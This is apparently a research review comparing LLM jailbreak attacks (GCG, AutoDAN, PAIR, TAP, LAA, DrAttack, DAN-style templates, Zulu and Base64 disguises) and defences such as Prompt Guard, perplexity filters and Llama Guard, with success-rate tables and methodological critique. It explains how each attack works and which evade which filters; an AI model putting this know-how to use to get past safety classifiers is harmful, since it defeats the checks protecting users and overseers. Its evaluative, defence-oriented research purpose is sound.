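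As judged by GPT-4o, success then fell to 40% on Llama 3.2 1B and 4% on GPT-OSS-20B. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, and suggest that good suffixes are harder to find for larger models. They may be right, but the three models come from three developers and differ in safety training as well as size. The searches were also kept small to save computing time, and a longer search might have found more good suffixes.

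COLD also follows gradients, but instead of swapping tokens, it gives each position in the text a set of adjustable scores over the whole vocabulary. It moves those scores in the direction the gradient indicates while adding some random noise, then converts them into words. This technique adapts Langevin dynamics, a sampling method from physics. COLD also favours fluent text, so Chu and colleagues' perplexity filter let through all of its prompts but only a fifth of GCG's. They tested only the version of COLD that adds a suffix, because they found that the public code had incorrect settings for the other versions.

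PAIR and TAP need neither gradients nor probabilities. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt and a judge model scores the target's reply. The attacker then uses the score to write a better prompt. TAP explores several lines of revision as branches of a tree. It also uses an evaluator to predict which candidates are likely to succeed, so it can discard the others early.

PAIR's attacker model writes new prose for each request, so two of its prompts may have little wording in common. Their ideas aren't necessarily original, because the model's training data presumably included role-play and other familiar tricks, and it may well use them. But since PAIR doesn't start from a seed, its prompts have no inherited passage for a filter to look for.

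DrAttack, the automated member of the obfuscation-based class, breaks the forbidden question into separate pieces and replaces words with harmless-looking synonyms. It uses auxiliary language models to prepare the material and evaluate the replies. The attack looks like a case of what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation, since the target can reassemble a meaning from pieces that don't resemble anything it learned to refuse. DrAttack is also similar to PAIR and TAP in that it needs only black-box access and most of its wording depends on the question. Fragmentation is the clearest sign of its use.

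### Length and running time

All four seeded attacks in Chu and colleagues' study, counting MasterKey, produce prompts that average more than 300 tokens, at least 20 times the length of the plain question. PAIR's and TAP's prompts are relatively short, and those from GCG and COLD are shorter still, because both attacks add a fixed-length suffix. A Zulu translation averages 38 tokens. Longer prompts cost the attacker more money, since commercial providers charge by the token, and can slow the reply. They also give a filter more text to recognise, at least when the extra text is the same every time.

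Chu and colleagues also timed each attack on their full set of 160 questions. The averages below cover the five open models on which all eight attacks ran. (The published averages for the black-box attacks include commercial models as well, which were mostly quicker, so they aren't directly comparable with those for GCG, COLD and AutoDAN.)

| Attack | Starts from a seed | Minutes for 160 questions | Minutes per question |
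|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Yes | 389 | 2.4 |
| DrAttack | No | 546 | 3.4 |
| COLD | No | 578 | 3.6 |
| LAA | Yes | 686 | 4.3 |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 699 | 4.4 |
| PAIR | No | 784 | 4.9 |
| TAP | No | 850 | 5.3 |
| GCG | No | 2,162 | 13.5 |

GCG, which has no seed, takes just over three times as long as AutoDAN, which has one, but the rest of the table gives little support for the idea that seeds save time. COLD and DrAttack are both faster than AutoDAN without a seed. GPTFuzz is fast partly because it uses a small local classifier instead of calling a large judge model. GCG is the outlier, and its slowness seems to come from its particular search method.

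Even the comparison between GCG and AutoDAN is uncertain. Liu and colleagues timed both attacks and found a much smaller difference, with 922 seconds per request for GCG and 715 for the full version of AutoDAN, a ratio of about 1.3. On Llama 2, GCG took roughly 15 to 16 minutes per request in both studies, but AutoDAN took Liu and colleagues about 12 minutes and Chu and colleagues about 5. The studies used different hardware and different limits on how long each search could run, so even the agreement on GCG is partly a coincidence. Chu and colleagues recommend using their times only for qualitative comparison, because many of the attacks have to wait for commercial models to respond over the internet.

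Hand-written prompts take much less time to run than any of these. Chu and colleagues count the running time as zero, since the attacker only has to paste in the question. That figure leaves out the time people spent writing the prompts, and the seeded attacks also rely on this uncounted work.

### Traces in the text

The table lists the feedback that guides each search and the features of the finished prompt that a defence could detect.

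| Family and attack | Seed | Feedback | Access | Trace in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: AIM, DAN and similar | None; people wrote the prompt | None when sent | Black-box | Long role-play or set of rules, identical for every request |
| Seeded: AutoDAN | DAN-type prompt | Probability of an accepting opening | White-box | Long, fluent rewording of the seed |
| Seeded: GPTFuzz | Pool of 77 templates | Classifier's verdict on the reply | Black-box | Long scenario with a slot for the question, in the style of the seeds |
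| Seeded: LAA | Adversarial template | Whether a random change to the suffix helps | Black-box | Long template, the question in its original words and a searched suffix |
| Unseeded: GCG | None | Gradients of the loss for an accepting opening | White-box | Plain request followed by a random-looking suffix |
| Unseeded: COLD | None | Gradients, with a preference for fluent text | White-box | Plain request followed by a more fluent suffix |
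| Unseeded: PAIR and TAP | None | Judge model's score; TAP also discards weak candidates | Black-box | Ordinary prose that varies with the request |
| Unseeded: DrAttack | None | Auxiliary model's evaluation of the reply | Black-box | Question in fragments, with synonyms for telling words |

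## Seventeen attacks tested with and without defences

If filters can recognise an attack by its wording, prompts with a stock template or a jumbled suffix should work well against an unprotected model and badly against a filtered one. Chu and colleagues tested this for 17 attacks, using the same questions and evaluator throughout.

### How the test worked

Chu and colleagues merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories of forbidden use. They collected or generated ten questions for each category, 160 in all, and two people then checked them. The researchers left out child endangerment after OpenAI warned them that it prohibits submitting such material for any purpose.

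Five of the nine target models are small open ones: Vicuna, ChatGLM3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The researchers accessed the other four (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM2 and DeepSeek-V3) through their developers' interfaces. An older version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, leaves out DeepSeek-V3 and reports an average success rate of 85% instead of 87% for LAA, the strongest attack. LAA succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3, which accounts for the whole difference.

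GPT-4-Turbo evaluates each response by checking whether it does more than repeat or translate the question, whether it gives any of the information requested, and whether it is relevant. A response must pass all three checks to count as a success. On a sample of 640 responses, this judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 94.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for phrase matching and 67.0% for a model that gives a single verdict. Its designers reported those figures, and it did less well in Mu's outside comparison. The judge can count an answer as a success even if it breaks off early or gives general advice in place of the specifics requested, so the rates below probably overstate how much usable help an attacker would get.

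Chu and colleagues scored one response per question for each attack except Generation Exploitation, for which they scored 50. Its 68% average isn't comparable with the others, so the comparisons below exclude it. They also limited how many times a search could revise its prompt, but what counts as a revision differs between methods, so the limits are only roughly equal. LAA had a further advantage because, where available, it used templates its designers had prepared for particular models.

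### Results without defences

LAA has the highest published average at 87%, followed by AutoDAN at 70%, TAP at 65% and PAIR at 64%. GCG reached 57%. The three hand-written prompts scored between 43% and 62%, which would mean that the best of them, AIM, beat GCG without any computation.

That comparison puts GCG at a disadvantage, because the averages for white-box attacks cover only the five open models, and three of those are Llama models, which resisted attacks better than any others in the study. Over the same five models, AIM's average falls from 62% to 41%. TAP falls to 57% and PAIR to 53%, so their lead over GCG disappears. LAA, at 85%, and AutoDAN, at 70%, stay ahead of GCG.

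A bigger difficulty is that the models answered 42% of the forbidden questions with no attack at all. This baseline rate varied widely by subject. It was 3% for illegal activities and 94% for questions about using AI without disclosing it. The models answered at least 78% of the plain questions in each of six categories: undisclosed AI use, impersonation, political activities, adult content, infringement of well-being and unauthorised professional advice. In the other ten categories, the highest rate was 34%.

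Chu and colleagues suspect that the people who rated answers during safety training paid less attention to the six lenient categories, or that developers chose to make the models helpful there. Developers may also never have forbidden some of the questions. In the study's comparison of policies, only OpenAI and Microsoft explicitly list political activities, and only OpenAI and Meta the disclosure of AI use. If a Google model helps with a campaign leaflet, it breaks a rule in the merged policy but not necessarily one of Google's.

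An overall average combines these two groups of questions, which attacks affect in opposite directions. Across all 17 attacks and nine models, the attacks raised the success rate from about 15% to 46% in the ten strict categories and lowered it from about 85% to 67% in the six lenient ones. The rate fell in the lenient categories because a model that would have answered the plain question may refuse a suspicious prompt or fail to understand a disguised one.

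The table separates the groups. Its last three columns average the study's results over the same five open models for every attack.

| Attack | Starts from a seed | Published average | Five open models | Strict categories | Lenient categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Yes | 87% | 85% | 77% | 97% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 70% | 58% | 89% |
| GPTFuzz | Yes | 58% | 53% | 49% | 59% |
| DrAttack | No | 63% | 52% | 44% | 65% |
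| GCG | No | 57% | 57% | 43% | 81% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 53% | 41% | 74% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 57% | 40% | 85% |
| AIM | Hand-written | 62% | 41% | 40% | 43% |
| MasterKey | Yes | 56% | 39% | 36% | 42% |
| AdvPrompter | No | 34% | 34% | 27% | 47% |
| COLD | No | 45% | 45% | 23% | 82% |
| No attack | – | 42% | 40% | 13% | 84% |

The three heuristic-based attacks rank highest in the strict categories. GPTFuzz and PAIR were level overall, but GPTFuzz leads by eight points when the easy questions are excluded. The claim that heuristic-based attacks can succeed very often therefore looks somewhat stronger. COLD adds only five points to the baseline overall, but ten on questions that models usually refuse. AdvPrompter averages below the baseline overall but doubles the success rate in the strict categories.

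Much of the heuristic-based class's lead comes from the two weakest models, Vicuna and ChatGLM3. On the three Llama models alone, LAA succeeded on 64% of the strict questions, AutoDAN on 36%, GCG on 35%, PAIR on 29% and GPTFuzz on 25%, against 7% with no attack. So on these better-trained models, only LAA clearly outperformed GCG, and AutoDAN did no better than GCG. On Llama 3.1, LAA succeeded on only 30%, slightly behind both AutoDAN and GCG. Differences of a few points mean little here, because with 160 questions a rate near 50% on one model has a margin of error of about eight points, and the margin for a subset of the questions is wider.

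Hand-written prompts rarely worked on the newer Llama models. AIM and Devmode v2 scored 0% on both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Devmoderanti scored 2% and 0%, although both models answered 39% of the same questions when asked directly. MasterKey, in effect a reworded AIM, scored 7% and 5%. GPTFuzz also did worse than asking directly, at 31% and 25%. But AutoDAN scored 52% and 50%, and LAA 88% and 55%, so a model that resists known jailbreak templates can evidently still be jailbroken by some searches that start from one.

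Simple disguises showed the opposite pattern. Translating questions into Zulu succeeded on 79% of them for GPT-3.5 and 76% for GPT-4, but on no more than 21% for any open model. The 30% average for Zulu across all nine models hides this difference and is close to almost none of their individual rates.

Chu and colleagues also repeated the black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. After OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a new version in mid-February, every attack on it except PAIR became less successful. The hand-written prompts and most of the disguises lost much of their effect, while GPTFuzz and TAP stayed relatively stable. AIM's 99% success rate on GPT-3.5 in the main results presumably dates from before that update. Results on GPT-4 changed little over the same months.

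### Transfer to other models

Chu and colleagues took the prompts that nine attacks had produced against Vicuna and tried them on the other eight models. GCG and AutoDAN need a model's weights, so these transfer results are the only ones for those two attacks on commercial models.

| Attack | Starts from a seed | Average on the other eight models |
|---|---|---|
| LAA | Yes | 63% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 55% |
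| TAP | No | 54% |
| DrAttack | No | 45% |
| GPTFuzz | Yes | 41% |
| PAIR | No | 40% |
| GCG | No | 35% |
| AdvPrompter | No | 35% |
| COLD | No | 32% |
| No attack | – | 40% |

GCG's transferred prompts succeeded less often on average than plain questions. On GPT-3.5 they matched the baseline rate of 44%, and on GPT-4 they succeeded 36% of the time against a baseline of 38%. The results by category for the four open target models show little sign that transferred suffixes helped with hard questions but lowered the average by making some easy ones fail. In the strict categories, GCG's prompts succeeded 12% of the time and plain questions 9%.

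LAA and AutoDAN did better in those categories, at 27% and 29%, though most of their successes were on ChatGLM3. On the three Llama models they succeeded only 11% and 12% of the time, against a baseline of 7%. None of the nine transferred attacks reached the overall baseline on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. AutoDAN's success rate on the commercial models ranged from 82% on PaLM2 to 34% on GPT-4, where plain questions did slightly better.

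Chu and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer far more through their meaning than through particular tokens. A role-play has the same meaning for any model that can process English, whereas GCG tunes its suffix to one model's gradients. TAP's result fits this explanation, since its prompts are ordinary prose and transferred almost as well as AutoDAN's despite having no seed. PAIR fits less well, because it also writes ordinary prose but its transferred prompts did no better than plain questions. All the prompts came from one small model, so the ranking might change with a different source model.

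### Results with defences

The eight defences work in different ways. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to answer responsibly. OpenAI's moderation system and three generations of Meta's Llama Guard are classifiers for harmful content. Prompt Guard, also from Meta, is a much smaller prompt classifier, a separate model that labels an input before the main model answers. It learned to detect signs of an attack from a large collection of known attacks. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds too improbable. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version.

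Chu and colleagues tested 16 attacks, excluding Generation Exploitation, against each of eight defences separately and against all eight together. The table shows average success rates for four contrasting defences and for all eight together. As before, the averages for AutoDAN, GCG, COLD and AdvPrompter cover only the open models. The study doesn't give results with defences for individual models, so we can't compare all the attacks on the same models.

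| Attack | No defence | Prompt Guard | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hand-written* | | | | | | |
| AIM | 62% | 0% | 62% | 3% | 33% | 0% |
| *Seeded* | | | | | | |
| LAA | 87% | 0% | 87% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 0% | 70% | 1% | 36% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | 58% | 1% | 58% | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| MasterKey | 56% | 0% | 56% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
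| *Unseeded* | | | | | | |
| GCG | 57% | 12% | 9% | 46% | 17% | 2% |
| COLD | 45% | 39% | 45% | 34% | 25% | 17% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 64% | 33% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 65% | 35% | 38% | 19% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 57% | 63% | 58% | 41% | 36% |
| AdvPrompter | 34% | 29% | 34% | 24% | 12% | 4% |
| *Simple disguises* | | | | | | |
| Zulu | 30% | 29% | 4% | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| Base64 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
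| Combination | 28% | 28% | 28% | 10% | 15% | 6% |

Prompt Guard alone reduced the success rate of every hand-written prompt and every seeded attack to 1% or less. LAA, the strongest attack in the study, fell from 87% to 0%. Among the unseeded attacks, only GCG lost most of its success, while PAIR, TAP and DrAttack each lost six to eight percentage points.

Whether a person or a program produced the prompt doesn't predict these results. AIM is hand-written and LAA comes from an automated search, yet both fell to zero, while PAIR, which is also automated, kept most of its success against Prompt Guard. Whether an attack has a seed is a much better predictor, but GCG has no seed and still fell to 2% under the combined defences, largely because the perplexity filter caught its random-looking suffixes. Fluent text alone didn't protect AutoDAN, whose prompts all passed the perplexity filter but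 were all caught by Prompt Guard. The four attacks that kept more than 15% under all eight defences are the ones that have no seed and also avoid random-looking text.

AdvPrompter doesn't fit this pattern well. It has no seed, and its suffixes are fluent enough to pass the perplexity filter every time, but the combined defences cut its success rate from 34% to 4%. The Llama Guard models accounted for much of this drop. AdvPrompter adds a suffix to the harmful question but leaves the question readable, so a classifier for harmful content can still detect it. DrAttack breaks the question up and replaces its revealing words, which may be why it held up best. How visible the request is therefore seems to matter, as well as the seed and the style.

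Seeded and unseeded attacks differ sharply in success rate under Prompt Guard and, to a lesser degree, under erase-and-check. Without a defence, the four seeded attacks average 68% and the six unseeded ones 55%. Prompt Guard lowers these averages to less than 1% and 42%. Llama Guard 3 lowers them to 23% and 28%, and the original Llama Guard to 38% and 40%, so both reduce the seeded attacks more. Self-Reminder lowers the success rate of every attack by three to nine points, and OpenAI's moderation system has almost no effect except on GPTFuzz.

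Chu and colleagues attribute the division to seeded prompts resembling one another and differing from ordinary requests. This is probably right for Prompt Guard, but the experiment can't establish it because no attack ran both with and without a seed. The seeded prompts are also far longer than most of the others. Erase-and-check inspects many more shortened versions of a long prompt, so it presumably has more chances to flag one, whether or not the prompt was seeded. Four seeded attacks are also a small sample, especially since one is a rewrite of AIM and the others begin from similar jailbreak templates.

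### What the defended rates leave out

A success rate of 0% under Prompt Guard means only that the classifier recognised the attack prompts, not that it protects against the harmful requests they carried. Chu and colleagues never ran those requests on their own under any of the defences, so their results don't show how many the models would still have answered.

Prompt Guard probably lets through a high share of plain questions. According to the model card for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the classifier's jailbreak label applies to text that explicitly tries to override a model's instructions or training, which an ordinary question about tax fraud does not do. Prompt Guard also let through 87% of COLD's prompts and 89% of AdvPrompter's, which suggests the same, since both attacks add a suffix to a readable question. If plain questions pass about as often, someone who dropped LAA and asked the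 question directly would raise their success rate from 0% to near the baseline of 42%, mostly on subjects from the lenient categories.

The perplexity filter would have let all the plain questions through, because the researchers set its threshold slightly above the highest perplexity in the question set. The Llama Guard models would certainly have blocked some, since they classify content. But they may well block fewer questions on the same subjects where the main models refuse less often, and the study doesn't report their results by category.

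The same gap makes the surviving attacks hard to interpret. Under all eight defences, 19% of PAIR's prompts reached a model and 16% of all its prompts succeeded, so about five in six of those that reached a model got an answer. Without defences, only 64% did. TAP's rate rose similarly, from 65% to about 83%. This is probably because the filters stopped the more alarming questions and passed the milder ones, which models tend to answer anyway.

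If so, some of the apparent resistance to defences only reflects the baseline. The six lenient categories contain 60 of the 160 questions, or 37.5%. The successes that PAIR (16%), COLD (17%) and TAP (19%) still had against the defences could in principle all be on those 60 questions. DrAttack's 36% almost certainly couldn't, because even without defences it succeeded on only 65% of the lenient questions put to the open models, or 24% of the full set. DrAttack is therefore the study's best evidence that an attack can get seriously harmful requests past all eight defences. Judging the other three would require testing the plain questions under the same conditions.

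The study also does not report, in its main text or appendices, how often the defences block harmless prompts. Its two measures, success rate and bypass rate, count only attack prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on both. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of defences of this kind, proposes that testers also report a defence's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it blocks, and the extra computation it requires.

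False alarms are probably a problem for Prompt Guard. Meta recommends using it without further training only in high-risk settings where "some false positives are tolerable". According to Meta's card for its successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the original catches 21.2% of attacks and the new version 97.5% when both are set to block 1% of harmless English prompts. Those figures come from a private test set with different attacks, so they don't contradict the near-perfect results in *JailbreakRadar*, but they suggest that the original classifier's high detection rates can come with many false alarms. Chu and colleagues don't report which threshold they used, or whether they counted Prompt Guard's separate label for injected instructions, which Meta advises against applying to users' own messages.

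Published figures for Llama Guard are lower. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that it rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%), including 22 from a set of 1,000 designed to expose excessive refusal. A system that blocks every prompt flagged by any of its filters has a false positive rate at least as high as that of its worst filter. The combination of eight defences that brought LAA's success rate to zero might be too obstructive for an ordinary product, but the study does not provide enough information to tell.

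The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so its absolute rates are weak evidence about the systems in use now. The defence evaluation was also static. The study applied the defences to prompts that the attacks had already produced, so no search could adapt to Prompt Guard by looking for wording it would miss. Chu and colleagues recommend that researchers give heuristic-based attacks lower priority because defences stop them so easily. That advice makes sense for the kind of prompts they tested when the classifier recognises the templates, but they did not test a seeded search whose feedback included the classifier's output.

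## What other comparisons of the two kinds found

Two papers from 2026 make opposite claims about which kind of attack succeeds more often. Xu and colleagues write that optimisation-based attacks do better than prompts written by experts or by language models. In *EquaCode*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) write that manual attacks "typically achieve higher success rates" than automated ones. Each team also introduced a new attack of the kind it ranked higher.

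### Two claims and their evidence

Xu and colleagues compared ten attacks on three small open models. None of the ten is a hand-written prompt, so the experiment can't support the part of the claim about hand-crafting. It also compared attacks that search using the model's gradients or probabilities with attacks written by language models, but the two kinds differed clearly only on Llama 2, where GCG scored 54%, AutoDAN 26%, PAIR 10% and TAP 4%. On Vicuna and Mistral, all four scored at least 90%.

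TAO-Attack and I-GCG, a 2025 refinement of GCG, had a 100% success rate on all three models. Part of that success came from starting each search with a suffix that the program had already optimised on an easier request. This starting suffix works much like a seed, except that a program wrote it. In a separate test where the searches began from a fixed suffix, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2 and I-GCG on 68%.

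Liang and colleagues make their claim about manual attacks in their introduction without a citation, so the evidence has to come from their own results. They list 16 attacks on six models, five from OpenAI plus Llama 3.1 405B. They call an attack "manual" if a person devised a fixed way of presenting the request. Most of their examples encode or disguise the request, and *JailbreakRadar* would probably class these as obfuscation. They didn't test DAN. The attack closest to the role-plays that people traded online is DeepInception, which uses nested stories and averaged 23%.

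EquaCode, which recasts a request as a mathematics and programming task, had the highest average success rate at 79%. The other seven manual attacks averaged 36% and the eight automated ones 28%. FlipAttack (75%), DRA (71%) and CodeChameleon (57%) raised the manual average, while ArtPrompt scored only 4%. The median was 23% for those seven manual attacks and 31% for the automated ones, so the claim that manual attacks typically succeed more often is hard to defend.

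Even that comparison depends on how one attack is classified. Liang and colleagues list ReNeLLM, which scored 64%, as automated in their results table but as manual in their description of the experiment. Counting it as manual changes the medians to 40% for manual attacks and 27% for automated ones.

GCG, AutoDAN, COLD and MAC (another relative of GCG) were also at a disadvantage, because they need white-box access and could only attack these models by transfer. The other four automated attacks, which could query the target directly, had an average success rate of 42%, compared with 36% for the manual attacks other than EquaCode. On this evidence, some disguises devised by people work very well against OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 models, but manual attacks as a group have no clear lead over automated ones.

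Liang and colleagues' results also warrant caution because the team ran only their own attack, took the figures for rival attacks from the paper that introduced FlipAttack, and gave no baseline rate for plain requests.

### HarmBench and its successors

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared hand-written prompts directly with searches in *HarmBench*, an older and much larger study. They tested 18 attack methods on 33 models, including some that accept images. For the text models, they used 400 requests and judged most responses with their own classifier. Their hand-written prompts were a fixed set of templates similar to DAN, collected from the internet.

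The published averages for different attacks cover different sets of models, because GCG and AutoDAN could run only on open ones. The table therefore adds averages over the 19 open models on which every listed attack ran. It also shows the three Llama 2 models separately, along with R2D2, a model the researchers trained to resist GCG.

| Attack | Published average | 19 open models | Three Llama 2 models | R2D2 |
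|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 54% | 33% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 53% | 52% | 1% | 17% |
| TAP | 45% | 51% | 12% | 61% |
| PAIR | 41% | 46% | 13% | 48% |
| Hand-written templates | 27% | 34% | 2% | 14% |
| No attack | 25% | 29% | 2% | 14% |

All four automated attacks succeeded far more often than the hand-written templates, which barely beat plain requests. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over all the templates they tried, so an attacker who tries several and needs only one to work would do better than 27%. A quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text, which almost no attack obtained. On the 200 standard requests, the templates succeeded 32% of the time and plain requests 24%, compared with 69% for GCG and 68% for AutoDAN.

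On some commercial models, the templates worked less well than plain requests. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 25% of the template prompts and 21% of plain requests, while the November version answered 3% and 33%. As with AIM on Llama 3, the update apparently trained the model to detect the template but not to refuse the same question when asked directly.

The ranking of the automated attacks depended heavily on the model. GCG and AutoDAN had almost the same overall success rate, but on Llama 2 GCG succeeded on a third of requests and AutoDAN on almost none. Without the Llama 2 models and R2D2, AutoDAN did slightly better, at 65% to GCG's 62%. The ranking reversed on R2D2, which was trained against GCG. GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests there, while TAP still succeeded on 61%, so training against GCG's random-looking suffixes gave little protection against TAP's persuasive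 prose.

*HarmBench*'s ranking is now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use its requests and classifier. The attacks it compared had unequal budgets, and GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a small model. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues used the open model Mixtral in place of the commercial models that some attacks use as helpers, which may have weakened PAIR and TAP. The 18 methods in *HarmBench* don't include LAA, the strongest attack in *JailbreakRadar*. GCG led the *HarmBench* ranking on Llama 2 7B with a 33% success rate, but later researchers measured 82% for LAA on the same model, using the same classifier and most of the same requests.

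### A common limit on improbable text

That measurement comes from Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They wanted to stop attacks from winning merely because they were free to use gibberish. Their limit relies on a very simple language model, a table of how often each token follows each other token in a large collection of text. If P(b | a) is the share of occurrences of token a that token b follows, the perplexity of a run of eight tokens w₁ to w₈ is

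perplexity = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7)

A small correction keeps pairs that never occur in the collection from having zero probability. A prompt breaks the limit if any run of eight tokens scores above a threshold, which the researchers set so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

One comparison covered five attacks on ten open models, using 300 of the *HarmBench* requests. Each attack ran first in its original form and then in a version rebuilt to stay within the limit. PRS is called LAA in *JailbreakRadar*. BEAST adds a suffix built from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability.

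| Attack | Starts from a seed | Original attack, no limit | Rebuilt attack, within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (LAA) | Yes | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | No | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | No | 10% | 10% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks based on discrete optimisation (PRS and GCG) significantly outperform recent attacks based on language models. Their figures support this, but the two optimisation attacks differ greatly in both method and margin. PRS leads by nearly 60 points and puts its searched suffix inside a fixed, human-written template. GCG, whose search is unseeded, leads AutoDAN by only five points. It beats PAIR on nine of the ten models but AutoDAN on only six.

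Boreiko and colleagues also group the attacks differently from Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues count AutoDAN as optimisation, while Boreiko and colleagues treat it as one of the less successful attacks designed for fluency. Citing both papers as evidence for "optimisation" therefore combines two definitions. Neither team tested a purely hand-written prompt.

A static evaluation, without the rebuilding, would have ranked PAIR and AutoDAN ahead of PRS and GCG, because the limit cut the success rates of the original PRS and GCG attacks to almost nothing but hardly affected the fluent attacks. In *JailbreakRadar*, by contrast, every LAA prompt passed the perplexity filter, perhaps because a filter that averages over a whole prompt can miss a short strange passage in a long fluent template. The threshold for the limit was also lenient. With a stricter one that rejected 5% of ordinary text,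 the rebuilt PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B.

The attacks were matched less closely on compute than on perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, but each attack kept its own stopping rule, so the totals differed. This probably doesn't change which attack ranked first, since PRS had the highest success rate and needed the least computation. The small gap between GCG and AutoDAN is more doubtful.

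Some of the low scores may come mostly from classifier errors. Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 responses by hand, and the *HarmBench* classifier agreed with them 92% of the time. It missed 18% of real successes and counted 4% of failures as successes. The rebuilt PAIR scored between 2% and 5% on five of the six Llama models. An attack that never worked could get a similar score from this classifier, so the ranking of the weakest attacks on those models is unreliable.

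### Ready-made triggers in a student contest

Giarrusso and colleagues collected jailbreak attempts from people instead of running attacks on a fixed list of requests. In a contest at Sapienza University of Rome, 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students had two hours each and wrote mostly in Italian. The researchers sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations by technique. The attacks succeeded in 185 of them.

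The students had no time to run a search, but they could paste in triggers that earlier researchers had found by optimisation. These triggers had the highest success rate of any category in the main results, 23.5%. Data poisoning, which includes gradual escalation and planted examples, came next at 17.2%. Impersonation and fictional scenarios succeeded 15.1% of the time, and conversations with no particular technique succeeded 6.4% of the time.

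The triggers' 23.5% success rate comes from 12 successes in 51 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. In a separate analysis of individual techniques, DAN prompts had a higher success rate of 32%, but from an even smaller sample (7 of 22 conversations). The contest therefore doesn't establish that optimised text beats hand-written text.

It also measured something slightly different from the other studies, since some tasks asked students to make the model reveal a hidden word or state falsehoods, and the conversations averaged about three attacking messages. No program had optimised the triggers for Minerva, so their success suggests that old triggers can still work on a small model, but it is weaker evidence that search is the stronger method.

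### GCG on newer and larger models

In the 2025 re-test of GCG by Tan and colleagues, success as judged by GPT-4o fell from 63% on the smallest model to 4% on the largest. *HarmBench* isolates the effect of size better because it includes several sizes of the same model. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 33% of requests at 7 billion parameters, 30% at 13 billion and 38% at 70 billion. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and resistance within any of the six model families they examined. The decline is therefore more likely due to differences in safety training than to size.

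A model's resistance to GCG also depends on the kind of request. Tan and colleagues also tried GCG on harmful programming requests generated by GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate rose from 40% to 63% on Llama 3.2 1B and from 4% to 12% on GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that harmful intent is harder for models to detect in code.

Boreiko and colleagues measured a much lower success rate for GCG on Llama 3.2 1B, at 1%. They gave every model the safety instructions written for Llama 2, which made attacks harder, and the two teams used different requests and evaluators. Neither team isolated the cause of the difference. The 39-point gap for the same attack on the same model is larger than most of the gaps from which researchers have concluded that one attack works better than another.

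### How well gradient attacks transfer

GCG's practical value against closed commercial models depends on transfer. Results on OpenAI's models show fairly consistently that it transfers to GPT-3.5 but much less well to its successors. A single suffix that Xu and colleagues optimised on Vicuna succeeded on 30% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4% to Gemini 1.5, and none to GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 2. Liang and colleagues report a GCG success rate of 43% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but no more than 3% on any of the other five models.

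Improving the search helped much more on the older model than on the newer ones. TAO-Attack's transferred suffix had a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with GCG's 30%, but only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo and 4% on Gemini 2. The choice of Vicuna may matter here because its makers originally trained it on conversations with OpenAI's models, so a suffix that works on Vicuna might also suit GPT-3.5, though neither team tested this.

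*HarmBench* reports more successful transfer and includes a baseline of plain requests. Its transferred GCG prompts succeeded on 39% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, where plain requests succeeded on 21%. On GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 22% and about 9%. But the GCG prompts did no better than plain requests on Gemini Pro or the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their 22% success rate on that version of GPT-4 is not evidence of successful transfer.

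Prompts written in ordinary prose usually transferred better than those from GCG. Mazeika and colleagues used TAP to produce prompts against GPT-4, then tried them on other models, where they succeeded on 62% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 31% of requests to Gemini Pro. On Claude 1, however, GCG did better, with 12% against 2% for TAP. The seeded AutoDAN also transferred better than GCG in the figures from Liang and colleagues, reaching 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47% on GPT-4o, but only 3% on Llama 3.1 405B. AutoDAN's advantage over GCG agrees with the transfer results in *JailbreakRadar*, where meaning seemed to carry over better than particular tokens.

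### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Targets | Evaluator | Budget | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Open and commercial models from 2023 | Trained classifier | Unequal; long searches against fixed templates | GCG, 54%, just ahead of AutoDAN |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Ten open models with safety instructions | The same classifier | Compute counted but not equalised; one limit on perplexity | PRS (LAA), 82% |
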